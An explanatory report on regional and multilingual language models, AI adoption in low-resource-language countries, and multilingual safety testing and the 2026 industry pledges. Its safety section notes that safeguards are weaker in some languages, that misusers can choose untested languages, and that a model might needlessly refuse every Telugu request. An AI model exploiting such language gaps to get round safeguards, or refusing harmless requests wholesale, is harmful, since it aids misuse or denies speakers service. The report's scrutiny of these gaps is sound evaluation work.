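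| Language | Nemotron, 30 billion | SEA-LION, 30 billion | Nemotron, 120 billion | SEA-LION, 120 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 3.2 | 10.6 | 5.0 | 31.4 |
| Tamil | 22.5 | 33.1 | 21.8 | 56.4 |
| Filipino | 55.5 | 61.8 | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Thai | 62.9 | 62.6 | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| Indonesian | 65.4 | 65.9 | 70.8 | 73.1 |
| Average of seven languages | 46.9 | 51.6 | 49.3 | 63.4 |

The larger model improved most in Burmese and Tamil, where Nemotron was weakest, but its score of 31 in Burmese is still poor. The comparison shows how much adaptation improved Nemotron, but it doesn't include Gemma, Qwen or any commercial model, so it can't show whether SEA-LION is the best choice for a Burmese speaker.

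Adapting an existing model takes much less computing than training one from scratch. The processor counts and running times in *SEA-LION-v4.8* imply that the larger model took roughly 8,700 processor-hours, less than 1% of the million or so that BLOOM took. Most of the difference comes from starting with a model that Nvidia had already trained, and a small part comes from SEA-LION's newer, faster processors.

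Latam-GPT's builders took the same approach. They trained Llama 3.1 on 300 billion more tokens of Spanish, Portuguese and English text, much of it collected directly in Latin American countries, according to *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026). That is about 2% of the amount Meta used to train the original model.

Some African and Indian developers have trained small models from scratch instead. InkubaLM, which the South African company Lelapa AI released in 2024, has 0.4 billion parameters and covers Swahili, Yoruba, Hausa, Xhosa and Zulu. Its training text totalled about 2.4 billion tokens and included some English and French. India's Sarvam AI released Sarvam-1 the same year, which has 2 billion parameters and covers ten Indian languages, and has since built larger models. General models' limited coverage of African languages long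 gave developers in Africa a reason to build their own. *AfroBench* (2023), a comparison of models on these languages, describes several of the open models it tested as limited in this way.

### Cleaning web text in hundreds of languages

For BLOOM, fluent speakers chose many of the sources and set the filters. That is impractical for hundreds of languages, so later projects have automated most of the work. Google's MADLAD-400 (2023) kept a manual check at the end. Its builders looked at samples of the text sorted into each of 498 languages and dropped 79 of them, mostly because the text was too poor or in the wrong language.

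Penedo and colleagues released FineWeb2, which supplied the multilingual text for Apertus, in 2025. Its filters adjust automatically to each language. The researchers tested each cleaning step by training otherwise identical models on differently filtered text. Models trained on the finished collection generally did better than models trained on earlier collections. This is good evidence that cleaning helps, but the researchers developed the method on nine languages, and FineWeb2 has text in more than 1,000. Such an experiment isn't possible in a small language that has no test questions.

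EuroLLM's builders combined several existing collections, including MADLAD-400, and filtered them again. They discarded any document shorter than 200 characters or containing "lorem ipsum", the dummy text web designers use. They also removed paragraphs in which more than 40% of the characters were capitals. The 200-character limit affects languages differently, since 200 characters of Chinese hold much more content than 200 of Finnish.

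A classifier then scored each document from 0 to 5 for educational value, and the team saved the highest-scoring documents for the last stages of training. The classifier had learned from rated English pages translated into the other languages, so it may favour pages that resemble good English teaching material over, say, a well-written local newspaper.

### Continued pretraining and forgetting

Continued pretraining means training a finished model further on new text, usually with smaller changes to the parameters at each step. *Latxa* (2024), an early example, adapted Meta's Llama 2 to Basque. The method works because the model keeps much of what it learned in its original training, and a team with little text can build on that. Whether to use this method or train from scratch depends on how much text the language has.

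The new training can also overwrite old abilities, which researchers call forgetting. Builders usually counter this by mixing in the kinds of text the model has already learned from, so that training keeps correcting errors on that material. SEA-LION's builders included English reasoning and code for this reason.

Their smaller model still lost some knowledge that the Nemotron model it started from had. Its score on the knowledge tests fell from 61.6 to 53.3 in Malay and from 63.3 to 55.5 in Vietnamese, though it rose in Filipino and Indonesian. The larger model improved in every language tested, perhaps because its training was gentler, with less than a quarter as much new text and a maximum step size a third as large. Its size may also have helped. The smaller model's loss in Vietnamese could instead have come from merging in an Nvidia model that scored only 50.8 in that language. Merging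 can't explain the loss in Malay, because the Nvidia model scored 71.2 in Malay.

The new version of Apertus is also worse than the previous one in some languages. The table gives the smaller model's chrF scores, which measure overlap with a human translation.

| Translation | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| English to French | 60.8 | 61.4 |
| English to Filipino | 60.2 | 47.5 |
| English to Swahili (Tanzania) | 53.2 | 47.5 |
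| English to Urdu | 46.5 | 40.0 |
| English to Serbian (Cyrillic) | 54.9 | 8.2 |
| German to Romansh (standard form) | 56.0 | 65.7 |

The Serbian score probably collapsed because the new model writes Serbian in the Latin alphabet, which chrF counts as almost entirely wrong. The other losses look like forgetting. But the team changed both the pretraining and the fine-tuning, and these scores come from the finished models, so they don't show which stage caused the losses. A new release can be better on average but clearly worse for Swahili speakers.

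### Instruction data from speakers, translation and machines

Ideally, fluent speakers would write the instructions and answers used in fine-tuning, since they know what people in their country ask about and how they phrase it, but this is slow. Volunteers in Cohere's Aya project wrote or corrected about 204,000 examples in 65 languages. The project also assembled 513 million examples in 114 languages, mostly by translating existing datasets or fitting them into templates. Dozens of those languages had no examples from the volunteers.

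This difference in quantity makes it hard to compare the two kinds of data fairly. A model trained on translated examples may do better only because there are thousands of times more of them. A controlled test would train two copies of one model, one on each kind of data, using equal numbers of examples that cover the same tasks. Native speakers would judge the answers, because tests translated from English would favour the copy trained on translations.

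Translation works well for teaching a skill that does not depend on the language. Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Multilingual Bridges*, wanted Tiny Aya to reason in the user's language instead of English. They first removed instructions that translation would break, such as a request for exactly 50 words, then machine-translated written reasoning from English into 44 languages, generally with at most 5,000 examples per language. They combined the translations with more than a million English reasoning examples and 4.9 million ordinary instructions in 67 languages.

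The resulting model, Tiny Aya L2-Thinker, reasoned in the user's language more than 93% of the time across 60 languages, including languages for which it had no reasoning examples. In controlled comparisons, training on ordinary instructions in those languages made the model more accurate and more likely to reason in them. Such instructions are much cheaper to obtain than long reasoning texts, but English reasoning examples remained necessary for hard mathematics.

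Many builders now have other models write the answers they train on. EuroLLM's team collected public instructions, had several open models answer them, and used a reward model to choose the best answer to each. Reward models tend to favour some languages, but this matters little here because all the candidates answer the same instruction.

The new data improved EuroLLM. When the team fine-tuned a similar 22-billion-parameter base model on its new data instead of its old data, the score on translated MMLU rose from 61.2 to 65.6, and on MMLU-ProX from 39.3 to 46.8. Translation scores didn't change. Only about 20% of the new data is in languages other than English, while 60% is in English and the rest is mathematics, science and code. Much of the gain in the other languages must therefore be cross-lingual transfer.

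A model trained on machine-made answers can also pick up the weaknesses of the models that wrote them, such as poor Maltese. *Multilingual Arbitrage* (2024) describes how to reduce this problem by using a pool of models as teachers, including specialists in Chinese and Turkish, instead of a single teacher for all languages.

### Merging separately trained models

Merging combines two models of the same design by averaging their parameters. In the simplest version, each parameter θ of the merged model is

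θ = *w* × θ₁ + (1 − *w*) × θ₂

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the same parameter in the two originals, and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. This usually works only if both models descend from a common ancestor, because otherwise the same parameter does different jobs in each. Merging needs no further training, so a team can train an African and a European version separately and combine them afterwards. It can also restore forgotten abilities by merging an adapted model with the original.

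Mofakhami and colleagues compared three approaches: merging, training on the different kinds of data in sequence, and mixing all the data from the start. Mixing gave the best balance between correct answers and reasoning in the user's language.

They also found that one model trained on all regions together transferred better to new languages than models specialised in single regions, and that adding languages didn't reduce accuracy in those already covered. This seems to conflict with Cohere's argument for regional versions of Tiny Aya, which was that specialisation gives a model "stronger linguistic grounding and cultural nuance", according to BetaKit's *From Amharic to Zulu*. Both claims can be true, because the experiments measured reasoning and not cultural nuance. But the experiments covered only ten languages besides English, two from each region, and a model trained on two languages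 is a weak test of specialisation.

### What "supports a language" means

Builders use the same word for very different things. The table compares how many languages each project covers at different stages.

| Model | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Builders' own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 | 1,811 | 149 | 94 |
| Tiny Aya L2-Thinker | About 70 | 67, of which 45 with reasoning | 60 |
| SEA-LION v4.8 | At least 11 regional | 7 regional and English | 7 |

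The pretraining data for Apertus contains some text in 1,811 languages, though errors in automatic language detection make that count uncertain. Its builders tested the model in about 5% as many languages, which is still far more than most teams test. Nobody knows how well it works in most of the others.

EuroLLM's claim to support 35 languages is narrower but more meaningful, because its builders chose the languages in advance, gathered text for each and limited their multilingual tests to them. The model can fail completely in other languages. Xu and colleagues found that it scored only 9.8 in chrF when translating from English into Swahili, while Gemma 4 scored 61.8.

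Google says that Gemma was trained on text in over 140 languages but works "out of the box" in only about 35. Cohere Labs publishes a second reasoning model, Tiny Aya En-Thinker, which answers in many languages but reasons in English. Its model card lists reasoning data for English and 44 other languages, and only ordinary instructions for more than 20 others.

SEA-LION shows why the training stage matters. Its builders used Khmer and Lao text in pretraining but left both languages out of the tests. The tokenizer splits text in each language into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION's tokenizer did, so the model probably learned less from that text. Continued pretraining included no Filipino text, yet Filipino scores rose. *SEA-LION-v4.8* attributes the rise to transfer from other languages, but the team also used Filipino examples in fine-tuning, which may explain some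 of it.

### Regional models against general ones

The best argument for regional models is that they can learn languages large companies neglect. Romansh, the smallest of Switzerland's four national languages, has about 60,000 speakers. The table shows chrF scores from Xu and colleagues.

| Translation | Apertus 1.5, 8 billion | EuroLLM, 22 billion | Gemma 4, 31 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to Romansh (standard form) | 65.7 | 34.4 | 49.3 |
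| English to Estonian | 55.8 | 60.9 | 49.3 |
| English to Latvian | 54.8 | 59.0 | 54.5 |
| English to Vietnamese | 59.2 | 45.1 | 62.1 |

Apertus also beat Gemma by at least 13 points in each of the five regional varieties of Romansh. One of the Romansh test's creators contributed to Apertus, but the choice of test sentences is unlikely to explain such a large lead. EuroLLM likewise beat Gemma in Estonian and Latvian, which it was built for, but lost badly in Vietnamese, a language it wasn't built for. The comparison doesn't include the strongest commercial models, which may do better in all of these languages.

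The case for regional models is weaker on local knowledge. Apertus's builders wrote SwitzerlandQA, a set of questions about Switzerland. Their 70-billion-parameter model scored 69.8%, below Gemma 4 (77.8%) and Qwen 3.5 (74.3%), which each have less than half as many parameters. Gemma and Qwen were probably trained on more text about Switzerland, in English, German and French, than the Apertus team could collect under its stricter data rules.

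General models still know some regions better than others. In the test from *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, GPT-4.1-mini correctly answered 88.0% of questions about the culture of Spain but only 81.5% of those about Spanish-speaking Latin America, though the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty. PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, did no better than GPT-4.1-mini or Mistral's medium-sized model, so specialisation alone didn't close the gap.

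The strongest commercial systems are even harder to beat. GPT-5.4 played the dialogue games as well in Maltese as in English, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did very well on questions about Indian culture. A regional team with a few hundred billion tokens can't match the text and computing power used to train such models.

Control is another reason to build a regional model, even one that doesn't have the best scores. The Swiss canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider, according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026). Imanol Schlag, who co-leads the project, says there that Apertus isn't meant to compete with private companies' best models. The canton could also keep its documents private by running Gemma on its own computers, but Gemma doesn't come with a full record of its training data. Such a record matters to an office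 that has to justify its choice of software.

The builders of SEA-LION and Latam-GPT have less independence because Nvidia and Meta chose the original training text and the tokenizer. The builders also depend on those companies continuing to release models that others can adapt. But AI Singapore can switch to a better starting model whenever one appears. *OpenSeal* (2026) reports that earlier SEA-LION versions were based on Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

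Regional projects can also improve general models. The Apertus team has published its Romansh instructions and its questions about Switzerland, and AI Singapore runs a public leaderboard for its tests. Google or Alibaba could use this material to train and test their next models. That would help Romansh speakers, even if it reduced Apertus's lead.

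## What do the gaps mean for users and for safety testing?

A smaller share of people use AI in countries whose main language has little text online. Most of that difference is associated with lower incomes and poorer internet access, but Microsoft researchers attribute about 2 percentage points of it to language. Developers also do most of their safety training and testing in English, so they know less about how their models behave in other languages. In 2026, eleven AI developers made a voluntary promise to improve testing in neglected languages, and 60 organisations set a voluntary goal of making AI usable for another 3.4 billion people within five years.

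### AI use and a country's main language

Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, compared AI use in 147 economies. They sorted languages into high-, mid- and low-resource groups by how much text each has, estimated from the FineWeb2 collection of web pages. They used GPT-5 to identify each country's dominant language from its entry in the CIA's World Factbook. The table shows the share of working-age people who use AI tools.

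| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with a low-resource main language | 8.5% | 9.9% |
| Other countries | 17.2% | 21.3% |
| Difference (points) | 8.7 | 11.4 |
| Difference after adjustment (points) | 1.2 | 2.1 |

The adjustment gives more weight to comparison countries that resemble the low-resource group in income per person, access to electricity and the internet, and the age of the population. In 2025, less than a fifth of the original difference remained after the adjustment.

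By this estimate, without the language disadvantage, about 12.1% of people in the low-resource group would have used AI, instead of 10%. Actual adoption was therefore about 17% lower than predicted. Misra and colleagues describe the shortfall as about 20%, which comes from dividing the gap by the actual figure instead of the predicted one. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) repeats this as adoption 20% lower than predicted.

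The estimate is also uncertain. Four statistical methods give a 2025 gap of between 1.7 and 2.3 points, and two of the estimates have margins of error that just include zero. Few countries with a bigger main language resemble Malawi or Laos in income and infrastructure, so after weighting, the comparison group is equivalent to only about 21 countries. The rise from 1.2 to 2.1 points is well within the margin of error, and a separate test found no significant change between the two years.

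Some of the country labels are odd. Mali counts as high-resource, presumably because of French, while neighbouring Burkina Faso and Niger count as low-resource. Haiti is high-resource, although nearly everyone there speaks Haitian Creole. Indonesia is in the low-resource group even though the paper classes Indonesian as mid-resource. Random mislabelling usually hides a real effect rather than creating one, and Misra and colleagues got similar or larger estimates with other ways of classifying countries. More seriously, they didn't adjust for education or literacy. If literacy is lower in the low-resource group, some of the 2.1 points may be due to that rather than to the language people speak.

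The usage figures are also estimates. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion Technical Report*, built them from data that Microsoft's products send back, then adjusted for device access and phone use. The data come mainly from Windows computers and services such as Bing and Copilot, according to Arab News' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says*. The estimates depend heavily on the adjustments where most people go online by phone, as in much of Africa.

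Misra and colleagues measured how many people use AI, not how well it works for them, so their study can't establish their conclusion that the only solution is to build better training data for these languages. Bad answers may put people off, but so may higher prices for the same text or an app with menus in a foreign language. The usage figures also predate much of the recent progress in languages such as Yoruba.

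More recent figures offer indirect evidence that better models attract users. In the first quarter of 2026, 27.5% of people in the richer countries of the Global North used AI, compared with 15.4% in the Global South, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Use grew fastest in South Korea, Thailand and Japan, which Microsoft attributes partly to models getting better at Asian languages. But Korean, Thai and Japanese have far more text than Lao or Chichewa, so this growth is weak evidence about the languages with the largest gaps. Speaking English also doesn't guarantee a country a lead, since the United States ranked 21st, with 31.3%, while Norway reached 48.6%.

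### What national figures leave out

National averages don't show which language people use with a chatbot. Someone in Malawi may write to it in English because it answers badly in Chichewa, and would still count as a user. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* notes that there is little large-scale evidence on which languages people choose.

The averages also don't show whether the answers help users. A Gates Foundation report warned that if a pregnant woman in Malawi says her waters have broken, a model could translate this as her having "thrown away water", according to Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*. The example is hypothetical, but researchers who tested models in Swahili and Zulu found that wrong medical terms were common.

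Builders are more likely to catch such mistakes if they involve people who know the service's users. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes Samiksha, a set of tests that Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project developed with Indian community health workers. The workers could tell the developers which words people use for their symptoms and how long an answer they want. A test translated from English would miss this, and might also have too few questions about tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in the West.

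### Why safety training may not carry over from English

Developers have two main ways to stop a model from helping with something dangerous. They fine-tune it on examples of dangerous requests paired with refusals, and they add classifiers, separate programs that screen what users type and what the model writes. If both use mostly English training data, safety in other languages depends on cross-lingual transfer.

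Safety training in English probably carries over to other languages to some extent. BLOOM improved at tasks in other languages after fine-tuning on English alone, and current models seem to use concepts that their languages share. If a model represents a harmful request in Hausa in much the same way as its English translation, it should refuse both. But in languages with little training text, the model's internal representations tend to be less like the English ones, so refusals learned in English may be less reliable. AI graders used in training can make this worse if they are more lenient in some languages.

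Researchers have found that safeguards are weaker in some languages than in English, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum adds that nobody yet knows whether the models, the classifiers or both are responsible, and recommends testing the model separately from the finished product to find out. Retraining the model won't help much if the fault is in the classifier.

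A model's poor ability in a language offers some protection against misuse, since a model that writes bad Hausa isn't much use to a criminal who needs exact instructions. That protection disappears as the model improves, so a developer that makes its model better at Hausa without extending its safety training to that language could make it more dangerous.

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless questions, for example because it mistakes a local idiom for a threat. The Forum's July brief doesn't discuss needless refusals. But a test that counts only dangerous answers would give a perfect score to a model that refuses every request in Telugu, even though Telugu speakers couldn't use it.

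### How companies could test more languages

The Frontier Model Forum writes that safety training is rarely done outside English, and then only in a handful of high-resource languages. It gives no figures or source, but its members include companies that do such training. Most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 languages, and some cover fewer. AILuminate, a test from the industry group MLCommons, covers English, French and Chinese, with five Asian languages planned. Tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons are especially concentrated in English.

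The world has about 7,000 languages, but the 25 in Joshi and colleagues' top two classes have about 4.1 billion speakers, more than half the total. A test in 20 well-chosen languages could therefore cover most of a model's ordinary users. It protects less well against deliberate misuse, because someone who wants to misuse a model can choose a language that wasn't tested.

The Forum suggests dividing languages into three tiers. Developers would test fully in a few priority languages, chosen by factors such as number of speakers, script and the presence of groups likely to cause harm. They would run basic tests in a second tier and set a minimum standard of safety for low-resource languages. Tests for deliberate misuse should cover more languages than tests of ordinary use.

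For the most serious risks, the Forum wants developers to measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do. That amount depends on the language, since a web search in Korean finds different material from one in English. It also depends on the country, since an answer that would do little harm in one country might be a real help to an attacker in another where the law barely restricts access to biological materials.

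The Forum recommends testing with questions written by native speakers instead of machine translations of English tests, and it wants developers to check AI graders separately in each language. A test led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute shows why the graders need checking. Government bodies from several countries, including Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom, helped translate more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. The AI grader's verdicts differed substantially from those of human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. A shortage of text can't be the only reason, because Japanese has plenty. The Forum also wants developers to publish results for each language, because a single average can hide serious failures in one language.

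These recommendations are hard to follow all at once. Someone who checks a biology test in Telugu needs to know both biology and Telugu, and few such people are available. The questions may contain dangerous information, so every extra translator or translation service adds to the risk of a leak. Export-control laws can also restrict who may see the questions. The Forum doesn't say which languages belong in which tier, set a deadline or name any company that already follows all these practices.

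### The New Delhi commitments

The Forum's brief refers to a promise AI developers made at the India AI Impact Summit on 19 February 2026. The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* (2026) lists 11 signatories to the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Seven are international companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four are Indian developers (BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket). The list doesn't include Mistral or the Chinese companies behind Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM, although some of their open-weight models have large language gaps.

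The signatories promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in 2027. They also promised to improve testing across languages and cultures. To do this, companies and governments are to work together on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for under-represented languages, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). Each signatory can choose its own tools and methods.

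The promise about languages is almost impossible to break because it doesn't specify how many languages a company must test, how well a model must perform or when the work must be finished. A company that adds one new test in Hindi could say it has kept the promise.

Bhatia and colleagues, who work for civil society groups and universities, call the promise a massive step forward but worry that companies will treat it as a formality. They want independent researchers to run tests as well, and companies to publish detailed results regularly. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell was glad there were any commitments at all. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, objected that the official outcome left out many of the dangers discussed at the summit.

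The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary system that grew out of the G7's 2023 summit. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the reports. According to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, it planned to include those it received by 1 September 2026 in its next review. But Brookings, an American think tank, found that the format makes reports hard to compare and that the information needs stronger checks. Readers may learn that a company tested more languages but be unable to tell whether its model improved more than a competitor's.

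At the summit, Anthropic announced work on locally relevant tests with the Indian organisations Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI. The Forum's brief followed in July and offers advice on testing, but it contains no new results from the companies.

### The Gates Foundation's joint commitment

The second promise, made on 21 September 2026, is more ambitious. Sixty organisations set a goal that within five years, an estimated 3.4 billion people who speak under-represented languages will be able to use AI "in their own language and voice". The signatories listed in the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Nvidia, as well as Masakhane, Lelapa AI, AI Singapore, UNICEF and the World Bank. The OpenAI Foundation signed, but the company OpenAI isn't listed. Neither are the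 main Chinese developers, nor Meta and Cohere, which both made the New Delhi promise.

The signatories plan to build openly licensed language data, develop benchmarks to track progress, turn the data into working tools, and protect people's privacy and consent. The emphasis on voice suits languages such as Hindi, whose speakers publish much more online in speech than in writing. Google is already paying for Project Vaani, which aims to collect more than 150,000 hours of speech from every district of India, according to Pollard.

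This goal has a number of people and a deadline, but it is hard to measure because the commitment doesn't define "able to use". Builders already claim support for languages in which their models barely work, so a loose definition could let the coalition declare success early. The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* also doesn't list the languages or explain the estimate of 3.4 billion people. The figure matches the total number of speakers of languages in classes 0 to 3 on the scale by Joshi and colleagues. If the estimate comes from there, it includes speakers of Indonesian, which has a strong web presence, and much of the coalition's apparent progress could be in languages that need the least help.

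The organisers expect to spend the first year working out the coalition's structure and governance. A secretariat will track what each signatory has promised, and the Gates Foundation says the partners will report as they reach milestones. The Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), one of the signatories, has called on its technology partners to test their systems in low-resource languages, and CODI (2026) stresses that the scale of the effort matters only if they follow through.

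Some money is already available, though not all of it is for languages. A week before the announcement, the Gates Foundation committed $1 billion to AI for health, education and farming. In May, it agreed to a four-year, $200 million partnership with Anthropic that includes work on African languages, according to Reuters' *Anthropic, Gates Foundation launch $200 million partnership for AI in health, education* (2026). Anthropic's half is staff support and credits for using Claude. Both commitments came before the joint one, so they show that some partners were already investing but aren't evidence that the coalition has achieved anything yet.

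Better language data won't be enough by itself, because people also need electricity, an internet connection and an affordable device, as the signatories acknowledge. Nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. If the adjusted figures for AI use are roughly right, these obstacles and low incomes keep many more people from using AI than language does.
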